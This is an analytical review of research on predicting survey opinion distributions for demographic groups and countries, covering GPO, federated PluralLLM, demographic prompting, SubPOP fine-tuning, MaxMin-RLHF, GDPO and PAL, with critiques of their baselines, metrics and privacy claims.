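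The *PluralLLM* experiment used the same 14 countries as GPO, with 60% for training and 40% for testing. In each of the federated version's 1,300 rounds, every training country made six passes (local epochs), each with a new random set of context questions and targets. For comparison, Srewa and colleagues also trained the predictor centrally for 1,300 epochs, going through the countries one at a time in each epoch. They averaged all results over four runs with different random seeds. Both versions used Alpaca-7B embeddings, so in deployment each group would need to run a 7-billion-parameter model once or get the embeddings from the server.

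### Whether federated training is faster

The federated version converged at round 634 and the central version at epoch 1,180, which Srewa and colleagues describe as 46% faster. But a round involves more work than an epoch. During an epoch, the network makes one pass over each group's data, whereas during a round it makes six. The table compares the work up to convergence, assuming eight training countries:

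| | Federated | Central |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds or epochs | 634 | 1,180 |
| Passes for each country | 3,804 | 1,180 |
| Passes for all eight countries | 30,432 | 9,440 |
| Passes that must happen one after another | 3,804 | 9,440 |

Federated training therefore took about three times as much computation. It could still finish sooner if every country had its own computer, because the computers could run at the same time. Srewa and colleagues counted rounds instead of measuring time, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

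McMahan and colleagues designed the algorithm to do more computation on each client so that training would need fewer rounds of communication, since phones have fast processors but slow and unreliable connections. *Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, also describes communication as a key bottleneck. The bottleneck matters much less for eight polling organisations with good connections and a small model.

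Extra local training also saves fewer rounds when clients have different kinds of data. In one of McMahan and colleagues' tests, making ten local passes per round instead of one reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 9.4 when every client had a similar mix of data, so the total computation hardly changed. When the clients' data differed, the reduction was only a factor of 1.7, and the total computation was almost six times as high. Countries with different opinions are closer to the second case.

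The measure of convergence is also unusual. Each version counts as converged when it reaches 95% of its own final loss, so the two have different finishing points. This does not necessarily favour the federated version, whose loss was lower throughout. It would be clearer to compare how much computation each version needs to reach the same loss.

### Whether federated training is more accurate

On the test countries, the federated predictor's alignment score was about 4% higher than the central one's. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of distributed training. A simpler explanation is that the federated version trained more, making 7,800 passes over each country's data while the central version made 1,300. Running the central version for 7,800 passes, or the federated one with a single local pass per round, would show whether federated averaging itself improves the score.

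There is some reason to expect the opposite, because each copy of the network trains on only one country during its six local passes. It can therefore reduce its loss by memorising that country's answers without using the context examples. Central training makes this harder because the country changes after every update. The higher score suggests that six local passes were too few to cause serious harm, but more passes might.

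Srewa and colleagues also measured whether the predictor is equally accurate for all the test countries. They use the *Fairness Index*:

FI = 1 / (1 + (σ / μ)²)

Here μ is the average of the countries' alignment scores and σ is their standard deviation. The index is 1 when all the scores are equal. It was close to 1 for both versions, and before round 634 it averaged 0.04% higher for the federated one.

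This result is not very informative, because alignment scores nearly always produce a high index. If half the countries scored 0.90 and the other half 0.70, the index would still be 0.985. The result shows that federated training did not cause drastic inequality between countries, but a smaller difference that matters could easily go undetected.

### Which groups have the most influence

The averaging formula gives more influence to groups with larger datasets. This suits McMahan and colleagues, who want the model to perform well on the average data point, whichever client it comes from. This weighting is harder to justify when the clients are groups that deserve equal treatment.

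In *PluralLLM*, the size of a country's dataset depends on how many questions Pew asked there, not on the country's population or the number of people interviewed. Pew did not ask every question in every country. If it asked 2,000 questions in one country and 500 in another, and the questions had equal numbers of options, the first country's weights would count four times as much in the average. GPO's original training loop, by contrast, chooses every training group equally often.

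A simple alternative is to give each group the same weight in the average. Srewa and colleagues do not compare the two weightings, though they mention other ways of combining the groups' updates as future work. The problem does not arise when all groups answered the same questions, as the US groups in OpinionQA largely did.

### What the shared weights can reveal

Federated training keeps the answers off the server, but the server receives updated weights that depend on them. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the original data and usually contains much less. How much it reveals depends on the model. In a simple model with a separate weight for each word, the update can show exactly which words a person typed. The researchers consider large neural networks harder to attack, but acknowledge that attacks are still possible and that clients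 must place some trust in the server.

Srewa and colleagues warn in *PluralLLM* that an attacker could use shared model parameters to infer sensitive information, and that this risk may be greater for some groups than for others. They describe no protection beyond keeping the answers local, and they do not test such an attack, so their experiment provides no evidence of how private the method is.

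An attack on a group predictor could be easier because the survey questions are not secret, so an attacker would only need to recover the shares. A country that answered all 2,554 questions would have roughly 10,000 shares if there were about four options per question. An update contains a number for every weight in the network, probably many times more than 10,000, so it is probably large enough to encode all the shares. However, each update combines the effects of six passes with random context examples, which makes the original shares harder to recover.

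McMahan and colleagues suggest two further protections. Secure multiparty computation lets the server calculate the average without seeing any client's weights. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide each client's contribution. Both protect a client better when there are many clients. With 1,000 phones of equal weight, each contributes a thousandth of the average, but with eight countries, each contributes an eighth. Hiding one country's contribution therefore takes much more noise, which would make the predictor less accurate.

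The risk to individuals depends on the size of the group. National answer shares reveal almost nothing about any one respondent, and Pew already publishes them. The risk is higher for a small religious or local community, and highest for a single person. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals, using 40% of each person's answers to predict the rest. Anyone with the trained weights and a few of a person's answers could predict that person's other answers, even if those never left their device.

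## How well the predictor captures differences between groups

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared GPO with seven other ways of predicting a group's answers, and GPO was the most accurate. The comparisons do not show how much of this accuracy comes from predicting how people in general answer a question and how much comes from predicting how the group differs from other people.

### GPO's results in 2023

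Zhao and colleagues used two language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat. They trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Every method that learned from context examples received 15 with Alpaca and 20 with Llama2. They could not use more because few-shot prompting requires all the examples to fit into the language model's context window.

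| Method | How it predicts a new group's answers | Learns from other groups' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | Gives every option the same share | No |
| Unprompted language model | Uses the model's own probability for each option | No |
| Steered language model | Describes the group in the prompt | No |
| Few-shot prompt | Puts the context examples in the prompt | No |
| Fine-tuning per group | Trains the language model on the context examples | No |
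| Reward model per group | Trains the language model to output a share for each option | No |
| In-context fine-tuning | Trains one language model on many groups to use context examples | Yes |
| GPO | Trains a small network on many groups to use context examples | Yes |

On the US groups, GPO's alignment score was on average 7.1% higher than that of in-context fine-tuning, the second-best method. On the countries, GPO beat the second-best method by 8.4%. In-context fine-tuning came second there with Llama2 and third with Alpaca.

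The prompting methods did poorly. On the US groups, unprompted Alpaca scored about the same as a uniform guess. Llama2 scored lower, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to safety training that pushes it towards the least harmful option. Describing the group in the prompt helped somewhat, but adding context examples instead made the scores worse than with no prompt. The researchers suspect these prompts were formatted too differently from the models' training text. Since both models are from 2023, the results do not show how GPO would compare with prompting a current model.

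Fine-tuning a model for each group worked better than prompting. On both datasets, training a reward model for each group worked less well than fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. Fifteen questions with four options each provide only 60 shares, which is very little for a model with 7 billion parameters. The result shows that a large reward model learns badly from a handful of examples, but not that GPO would outperform it if every group supplied thousands.

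Zhao and colleagues tested how many examples are enough by varying the number for one country, Nigeria, using Llama2. GPO's score improved with fewer than ten examples. Few-shot prompting also improved with more examples, but its score soon levelled off and varied more between runs. Fine-tuning and the reward model improved slowly.

### The test on individuals

Zhao and colleagues also treated single people as groups. They chose 100 participants at random from each of OpinionQA's 15 surveys and took each person's answers to 30 questions. The task was to predict 18 of those answers, given the other 12 as context examples. Because a person chooses only one option, they counted a prediction as correct if that option received the highest predicted share. They trained GPO on 40% of the people and tested it on the other 60%.

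GPO was the most accurate method across the 15 surveys. The other methods included a language model whose prompt listed the person's income, religion, age and other characteristics. The comparison includes fine-tuning and reward models only for the gun survey.

The chart compares accuracy with random guessing, but always choosing the most popular answer to each question would be a better baseline. If 55% of people choose the most popular of four options, a predictor that always names that option is right 55% of the time without any information about the person, while random guessing is right 25% of the time. GPO could learn which answers are popular from the people in its training set, so the 12 context examples may contribute little to its lead over random guessing.

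### What the pooled average would score

For groups, the equivalent comparison is the pooled-average baseline. Consider two groups that answer a question as follows:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.075 |

The average has a Wasserstein distance of 0.125 from each group, so its alignment score is 1 − 0.125/3 = 0.958 for both. A uniform guess scores 0.75 for group A and 0.83 for group B. Using the average instead therefore removes most of the error, even though the average contains nothing that distinguishes A from B.

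GPO's scores on the US groups ranged from 0.920 to 0.946 with Alpaca, which is lower than the average's score in this example. Real groups may differ more than A and B do, especially on questions that Santurkar and colleagues selected because the groups often disagree on them. Zhao and colleagues included a uniform guess among their baselines but didn't test a pooled average, so their results don't show whether GPO did better than a pooled average would.

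Some evidence suggests that a pooled average would be hard to beat. Santurkar and colleagues compared each of 60 demographic groups with the US public as a whole, using all of OpinionQA's questions. Even the least typical group was closer to the public than any of the nine language models they tested. The public's answers therefore predict any group's answers better than the models predict the public's. This means a predictor could outperform the language models much more easily than it could outperform the average.

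Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide a rough estimate of the error from ignoring differences between countries in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, a study of simulated survey respondents. They took six World Values Survey questions on subjects such as happiness, abortion and national pride, and used the average answers across Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States as the prediction for each country. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real answers averaged only 0.022.

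GPO's formula uses the square root of this quantity, so using the average across countries to predict each country would score at least 0.85. This minimum is slightly too high because the average includes the country being predicted. Leaving that country out increases its distance from the average by about a fifth and lowers the minimum to roughly 0.82. With Alpaca, GPO scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on countries it was not trained on.

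This comparison cannot show that GPO is worse than a pooled average, because GPO's test covered many more questions and a different set of countries, which may disagree more. But a score of 0.8 alone does not show that a predictor can tell countries apart.

### Evidence that GPO uses the context

GPO's lead over the seven other methods is weak evidence that it captures group differences. Six of them get no data on how other groups answered the test questions, whereas GPO usually does. The seventh, in-context fine-tuning, usually gets this data too, but it trains on single answers sampled according to the share of the group that chose each one, while GPO trains on the shares themselves. GPO could therefore do better by estimating the average answer across groups more precisely.

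GPO's score on the US groups also rose as it trained on more of them. This could mean that it learned more about how groups differ, but a pooled average also becomes more reliable when it covers more groups.

The Nigerian results are better evidence that the predictor captures differences between groups, because its accuracy depends on the number of Nigerian examples, which would be very unlikely if it ignored them. But GPO never trained with fewer than 10 context items, so with very few examples it may have been less accurate than the pooled average, and more examples may only have closed that gap.

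Zhao and colleagues use pie charts to argue that GPO does more than learn the overall preferences in the dataset. One set shows six groups' answers to a question about climate change. Given 15 context examples, GPO correctly increased the predicted share of Hindus choosing the first option and kept a balanced distribution for college graduates. An appendix has similar charts for questions on same-sex marriage, immigration and other subjects. The charts show that GPO can change its prediction in the right direction, but there are too few examples to show how often it does.

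The later papers also do not compare their predictors with one that simply predicts the average answer. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa and colleagues compare their predictor only with a centrally trained version of GPO, and they chart its predictions for two groups on one question. Their December 2025 reinforcement learning study includes a method named "average", but it averages the groups' rewards, not their answers.

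*APPA* comes closest to testing the pooled average, though unintentionally, because Srewa and colleagues score a single answer per question against every group. Their results show that one answer for everybody can score well. After training, the best version of Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.861 across countries, and its lowest score for any country was 0.843. On the US groups, which they scored with the Wasserstein measure, the average was 0.872 and the lowest score was 0.842.

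The targets in that experiment came from the predictor, not from survey respondents, so the scores may be high because the groups hold similar opinions or because the predictor made them look more alike than they are. Comparing the spread of its predictions with the spread of the real survey answers, where those exist, would show which explanation is right.

### Tests that isolate group differences

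The simplest improvement is to report how much of the pooled average's error a predictor removes:

gain = (S − S_avg) / (1 − S_avg)

Here S is the predictor's alignment score and S_avg is the score of the pooled average. A gain of 0 means the predictor does no better than the average, and a gain of 1 means it is perfect. GPO's best result on OpinionQA, 0.946, would be a gain of about a third if the pooled average scored 0.92, but a negative gain if the average scored 0.95. For a fair comparison, the average should cover only the training groups. Sampling error keeps even an ideal predictor below 1, especially for small groups.

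A low gain does not show what went wrong. For that, one can subtract the pooled average from both the prediction and the real shares, then compare the two sets of differences. Their correlation shows whether the predictor moves each group in the right direction, and their relative size shows whether it moves the group far enough. The table applies this to group A from the earlier example:

| Prediction for group A | Alignment score | Gain | Correlation of differences | Predicted size / real size |
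|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 0.958 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Half the real difference | 0.979 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Twice the real difference | 0.958 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group B's answers | 0.917 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Group A's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A prediction that ignores the difference between the groups gets the same alignment score as one that doubles it. The next-to-last prediction reverses the direction of the difference and still scores 0.917.

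Subtracting the average across groups first is essential. Before this step, group B's shares have a correlation of 0.99 with group A's because both groups like the first option most and the last one least. After it, the correlation is −1.

A model can predict the whole population's ratings correctly even if it reverses the differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a model that swaps the shares of two equal-sized groups, 80% and 20%, and still gets the population total right. They measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The model's error is 0 for the population but 0.6 for each group. Predicting the pooled average for both groups would also match the population exactly, with an error of only 0.3 for each group, so in this example ignoring the differences between groups is more accurate than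 reversing them.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing a model's output with and without information about the group, and measuring both against the group's real answers. One could test GPO without retraining it by supplying Japanese context examples, asking it to predict Nigerian answers, and seeing how far the score falls. If the fall is small, the predictor is mostly relying on information about the question rather than the group.

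They also recommend including questions on which groups agree. A predictor that has learned to distinguish liberals from conservatives might predict different answers for them on every subject, even where they agree. Zhao and colleagues could not detect this error on OpinionQA because they used only the 500 divisive questions. The dataset has 998 others that would be suitable for testing this.

None of the four papers from GPO to APPA reports how much the predictor improves on the pooled average, how well predicted group differences correlate with actual ones, how the predictor performs when given another group's context examples, or separate results for questions on which groups agree. These tests would be easy to run because the necessary survey data are public and the predictors are small.

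### Flattening and exaggeration

Researchers have examined these problems more closely in language models that simulate survey respondents. Chae and colleagues measure the spread between countries by calculating how far each country's answers are from the average of all the countries:

CD = average of JS divergence(country's answers, average answers)

CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the real answers

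CD stands for cultural divergence, and CDP for Cultural Divergence Preservation. A CDP below 100% means the simulation makes countries too similar, which the researchers call flattening. A CDP above 100% means the simulation exaggerates their differences, which they call caricature. CD grows roughly with the square of the difference between shares, so halving every difference gives a CDP of about 25%, and doubling them gives about 400%.

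Chae and colleagues tested four language models on the six World Values Survey questions and on a 50-item personality test. For each country, they simulated 300 respondents with each of three types of prompt. When they described the respondent only as an average person born and living in the country, the models produced strong caricature, with a CDP between 184% and 501%. When they gave each respondent a detailed profile, including a job, beliefs and hobbies, the models flattened the differences between countries, with a CDP between 14% and 59%. If the flattening was even, those differences shrank to between 37% and 77% of their real size.

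The detailed profiles nevertheless had the lowest Jensen-Shannon error in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, so choosing the most accurate method would usually have meant choosing the one that reduced national differences the most. This reduction may be partly due to how the profiles were made, since the researchers drew the personal characteristics from the same fixed list for every country.

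Chae and colleagues also show why the usual error measures don't detect flattening. Giving every country the average answer added an error equal to only 9.3% of the language models' median error on the World Values Survey, and 2.3% on the personality test. The pooled average was far more accurate than any of the simulations. On the World Values Survey, its error was 0.022, compared with 0.085 for the best simulation.

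A CDP close to 100% does not guarantee accuracy. Gemma-3-4B scored 99% with a third type of prompt, which expanded one-line descriptions of people into character profiles, but its error was 0.331, about 15 times that of the pooled average. The simulated countries differed by the right amount, but their answers were wrong. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that CDP cannot detect when countries' answers have been swapped. It is therefore useful only alongside the gain and the correlation.

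*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports how often models correctly predicted whether a group's answer was above or below the national figure. The test covered 382 cases in which the difference was larger than sampling noise. The researchers' own model was right in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 scored between 79.3% and 82.9%. Partly because they answered in whole percentages, they left 14% to 20% of the groups exactly at the national figure, which counted as half right.

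In that study, the models differed more clearly in the direction of their errors than in total error. The researchers' model had a total variation distance of 0.061, only about a tenth lower than the statistical model's 0.068. But it moved its predictions for groups in the wrong direction about a third less often.

Other work suggests that knowing the subgroup may add little. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) models a population as a weighted mix of simulated respondents, and a subgroup as the same mix with different weights. Its baseline applies the whole population's weights to every subgroup, which is similar to using a pooled average. Weights fitted to each subgroup did better, but in one configuration they reduced the error only from 0.0092 to 0.0088.

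These results do not carry over directly to GPO, which is trained on real survey shares rather than a language model's portrayal of Kenyans. GPO is less likely to exaggerate differences between groups, but there is good reason to expect it to understate them. If it is trained to reduce squared error, as the design it adapts is, then when the context examples could describe several groups, the prediction that minimizes its expected error is the average of those groups.

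Even when each prediction is the best available guess, the predictions together make the groups look more alike than they are. The size of this effect depends on how informative the examples are. If they allow an ideal predictor to explain half the variance in how groups differ from the average, its predicted differences will have half the variance of the real ones, so they will typically be √0.5, or about 71%, as large.

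### Small and intersecting groups

Each of the 22 US groups in GPO's experiments shares a single trait, such as being a woman or being Hindu. Zhao and colleagues did not test combinations such as Hindu women, and neither did Srewa and colleagues in the later work. Wu and Bodhwani warn that success on two traits separately does not establish success on their combination. An invented example shows why. Suppose that the four groups below are equally large and that the figures are the shares who support a policy:

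| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 40 and over | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All ages | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Women and younger people are each ten points more supportive than the population as a whole. Adding both differences to the population's 50% gives an estimate of 70% for younger women, but the true figure is 80%. The estimates for the other three combinations of gender and age are also off by ten points, even though the figures used for men, women and both age groups are accurate.

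GPO can take context examples from younger women themselves, so it does not have to add effects in this way. But it needs their answers to some questions, and the number of respondents falls quickly as traits are combined. If 30% of people have one trait, 20% have a second and 20% have a third, and the traits are unrelated, only 1.2% have all three. In OpinionQA's smallest poll, that would be about 30 people.

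With so few respondents, a share on an evenly split question is typically wrong by about seven percentage points. In the earlier example, groups A and B were never more than five points from their average, so noise of this size could hide the difference between them. The predictor cannot adjust for this noise because its input does not include the number of respondents. If it trained mostly on large groups, it has learned to rely on the context examples more than it should for a small group.

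Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimates towards those of a larger group it belongs to. For example, the estimate for 30 younger women might give 30% weight to their own recorded share and 70% to the share for all women. As more younger women respond, their own answers get more weight. Pooling reduces noise but also shrinks real differences between the groups, so the right amount depends on how much small groups differ from the larger ones they belong to.

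Because OpinionQA contains individual answers, researchers could use it to test directly how group size affects GPO. They could draw 30 Republicans at random, use only their answers as context examples, and score the predictions against the answers of all the other Republicans. Repeating this with 100 and 1,000 people would show how small a group can be before its context examples make the predictions worse than the pooled average. GPO's test on individuals does not measure this, because it scores each prediction against the same person's answers rather than a wider group's.

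## Other ways to tell a model which group to predict

A group predictor needs a group's answers to some questions to predict that group's answers to others. Researchers have instead described the group in a prompt, trained a language model on survey answers labelled with group names, trained a separate model for each group, or learned different types of preference without naming any group.

### A demographic label in the prompt

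The simplest alternative is to tell a language model whose views to predict, such as those of a woman with a college degree. This requires no data from the group, because the model relies on what it learned about such people in training. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether naming a group this way brings a model's predictions closer to the group's real ratings.

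Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve were instruct models, trained further to follow requests. The models rated 7,210 texts on five-point scales, judging tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness, and workplace emails for politeness. The human ratings came from existing datasets. The researchers report a total of 43,402 human judgments by 971 annotators, although their figures for the three tasks add up to 47,740.

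For each text, they turned the model's probabilities for the five answers into a preference distribution and compared it with the group's real distribution, using the same Wasserstein alignment score as OpinionQA. They did this once without a label and once with a label that gave one or two of the group's attributes (gender, age, race and education). The change in the score shows whether the label moved the prediction towards the group's real distribution or away from it.

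#### Whose ratings the models match without a label

Without a label, the models generally came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated annotators. On average, base models scored 0.089 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, and instruct models scored 0.047 higher. On a five-point scale, a difference of 0.089 is equivalent to moving 36% of the predicted ratings by one point. The gaps shrank when the researchers allowed for differences in how many people from each group rated each text. The models matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

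#### What the labels changed

Demographic labels helped 10 of the 11 base models but only 5 of the 12 instruct models. They made no difference to 2 instruct models and made the other 5 worse. Among the instruct models, labels improved the score for White annotators and men but reduced it for Black and Asian annotators and women. The loss was largest for Black annotators, at 0.033 across the three tasks. Combining two labels did not help, since the loss for Black women was 0.036.

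Most of the harm came from the offensiveness task. The table shows the instruct models' results, with average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Label | Group's real difference from the average rating | Change in the model's rating | Change in alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |

Women rated the comments almost the same as the average annotator, but the label made the models predict higher ratings from women. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that labels trigger a stereotype about who takes offence.

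The label "Black" moved the ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. That exaggeration is too small to explain a loss of 0.074. The larger problem is that the models already rated the comments as more offensive than people did. For example, if a model's ratings without a label are 0.100 above the human average, they are only 0.048 above Black annotators' ratings. A label that added exactly the right difference, 0.052, would put them 0.100 above Black annotators' ratings, so even a perfectly accurate label would lower the score.

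The opposite happened with politeness. Without a label, the models gave emails an average rating of 0.38, compared with 0.58 from people. Adding a label tended to raise the models' ratings, which improved the score whether or not the group itself rated emails higher than average. Asian annotators rated emails 0.027 lower than average, but the label "Asian" raised the instruct models' ratings by 0.029. Only 5 of 11 labels moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed from the average.

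Comparing real and predicted differences therefore gives better evidence about the labels than the change in alignment score does. With the labels, the model predicted some real differences, but it also predicted some that did not exist and often got the direction wrong.

Larger instruct models matched human ratings better, but size had almost no correlation with how much labels helped (0.016). This suggests that larger models won't necessarily benefit more from labels, though the study did not include the strongest current models. It also covered only English texts and had about six judgments per text, so a group's distribution for one text may depend on two or three people.

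Giving the model more information about a person does not reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes to the prompt can reduce agreement with human annotators. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) studied models that answer surveys in place of real respondents. They found that comparisons between groups improved only when the prompt included the respondent's own record. Even then, the predicted group differences depended more on the demographic label than on the individual.

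### Training a language model on survey answers

A prompt relies on associations that the model picked up from general text, which rarely states what share of a group holds an opinion. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) provide this information by fine-tuning the model on survey results. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 preference distributions, each for one group and one question. Most of the questions come from Pew polls that are not in OpinionQA, and cover the same 22 US groups that Zhao and colleagues used for GPO. The other 133 come from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and are used only for testing.

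The prompt names the group and gives the question with its options. The model's probabilities for the option letters are its prediction of the share of the group that chose each option. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence of this prediction from the real shares. The divergence is large when the model gives a popular answer too little probability. If 30% of a group choose an option, a prediction of 20% adds 0.12 to the loss (using natural logarithms) and a prediction of 3% adds 0.69.

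Suh and colleagues compared the trained models with several kinds of prompt. One kind described the group in a question and answer, a first-person statement or an instruction. Another added five similar questions with their real answer shares. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better:

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
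| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B with its best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B trained on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B with its best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the untrained model ten times its size. Across the four models Suh and colleagues tested, training reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32% to 40%, judging by the scores in their table. They report a range of 32% to 46%, but the table does not support the higher figure.

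The last row estimates how much error sampling alone would cause, based on drawing new samples from the original respondents and comparing them with the full group. The best trained model's error is still much larger.

GPO scores slightly better than the SubPOP models on OpinionQA, if the two papers scale the distance in the same way. But the SubPOP models had a harder task, because they had no answers to the test questions from any group, whereas GPO usually did. GPO can therefore fill gaps in a survey that many groups have already answered, while a model trained on SubPOP can make predictions for a question that nobody has answered.

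#### Groups missing from the training data

Suh and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on groups that were not in the training data. They measured how much training closed the gap between the untrained model's distance and the resampled respondents' distance. Training closed an average of 46.7% of the gap for the 22 training groups and 44.7% for four age groups outside the training data. For people aged 18 to 29, it closed 54.9%, reducing the distance from 0.185 to 0.096.

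This does not prove that the model learned what young people think, because training also improves its general knowledge of how Americans answer surveys, and that alone would improve predictions for every group. Suh and colleagues therefore ran a further test on groups with six different levels of education. They asked the model to predict one group's answers, compared the prediction with another group's real answers, and repeated this for every pair of groups. Real groups disagree more when their levels of education are further apart. The model's predictions followed this pattern only after training.

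This swap test is good evidence that the trained model uses the label, and the papers on group predictors lack such a test. The model was trained on only two of the six education levels. However, the test does not compare the model with a pooled average, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from capturing group differences.

Some of the benefit of training requires little data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of four models on three surveys, about 3,000 individual answers were enough to bring the typical diversity of a model's answers within 10% of the population's. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. But they estimate that cutting Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data as they had.

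Capturing how groups relate to one another may be harder. *Population Fidelity* (2026), a study of World Values Survey answers in five countries, concludes that language models roughly match the typical answer but often get wrong which groups resemble each other. It attributes weak results mainly to this error, not simply to differences between groups being too small.

### A separate model for each group

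Another approach gives each group its own model, so one group's answers cannot influence predictions for another. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early example that used full-size reward models.

A single reward model's error for a group has a provable lower bound that rises as the group becomes more distinctive and makes up less of the data. In an experiment with two equally large groups, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group had ten times as many users, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

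The method does not need to know who belongs to which group. It finds the groups with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Start with one reward model for each group that the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned users.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

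Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 60 users from two groups with different preferences, and the algorithm sorted them all correctly after four rounds. They then trained a policy to raise the reward of the worst-off group. On one dataset, the minority's preferred model won 60% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 45% after training with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data.

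GPT-4 simulated the users in these experiments and also judged the final comparisons. Its instructions gave each group a clear and consistent preference, which makes the groups much easier to separate than groups of real people. The experiments show that the algorithm works when distinct groups exist, but not that it would find them among human annotators. With real data, developers would also have to choose the number of groups and collect enough comparisons to train a reward model for each.

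#### Modelling the opinions within a group

Even a reward model trained on one group averages over its members' disagreements. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO). Unlike the similarly named GPO, GDPO trains the policy itself to express the group's opinions in the proportions its members hold them.

Yao and colleagues first show that direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, made the policy increasingly favour majority opinions over minority ones during training. When members of a group disagree about which of two answers is better, their comparisons push the policy in opposite directions, and it moves towards the answer that more of them prefer.

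GDPO avoids this conflict by splitting each answer into two steps. The policy first chooses an opinion, which Yao and colleagues call a belief, and then writes a response that expresses it:

P(response) = Σ P(opinion) × P(response | opinion)

One part of the training matches the probability of each opinion to the share of the group that holds it. The other part uses DPO, but conditions each comparison of responses on the chosen opinion. For example, 56% of respondents to one question thought the European Union was doing a somewhat good job on climate change, and 8% thought it was doing a very bad job. The policy should choose the "very bad" opinion 8% of the time and then write a response that criticises the EU.

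Yao and colleagues turned GlobalOpinionQA questions into short dialogues and trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the real shares and those of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model:

| Country | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
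| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

GDPO reduced the distance by a third to nearly a half compared with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the dialogues for each country reword only 162 to 469 survey questions. If the test dialogues reword questions from the training data, these results show only that the model can reproduce shares it has already learned.

GDPO can produce free text, which group predictors have not yet been tested on, but its text is less reliable than its choice of opinion. GPT-4o classified only 57% to 59% of the responses in this experiment as expressing the chosen opinion. So the policy could choose opinions in almost exactly the right proportions and still write responses that don't express them.

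The method also needs a new model for every group, plus the group's real answer shares and sample responses for each opinion. A group predictor could supply missing shares, since GDPO can train towards any target distribution, but the policy would then also learn the predictor's errors.

### Learning types of preference without naming groups

Demographic groups may not be the best way to divide people, because members of the same group often disagree. Some methods don't name groups, and instead either state the desired qualities directly or learn the main types of preference from people's choices. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, state the qualities directly, using target scores for values such as care and authority.

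#### Prototypes in PAL

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each person as a mixture of a few *prototypes*, which are typical sets of preferences that the model learns from everyone's choices. In one version of the method, each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses, and prefers whichever response is closer to it:

ideal point = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p₁ to p_K are the prototypes and w₁ to w_K are the person's weights, which add up to one. Everyone shares the prototypes, so the model only has to learn the weights for a new person.

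Like GPO, PAL uses a few known choices to adapt to someone new, but it learns from individual people's comparisons of responses instead of a group's answer shares.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts. With ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted their other choices with 91.6% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a rival method. The test was easy, however, because the researchers used a version of the dataset in which the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority always prefers the shorter one. A single comparison is therefore enough to tell which type a user is.

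Results with real choices were much weaker. In an earlier version of the paper, *PAL* by Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), allowing for different types of people made almost no difference to accuracy for known users, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

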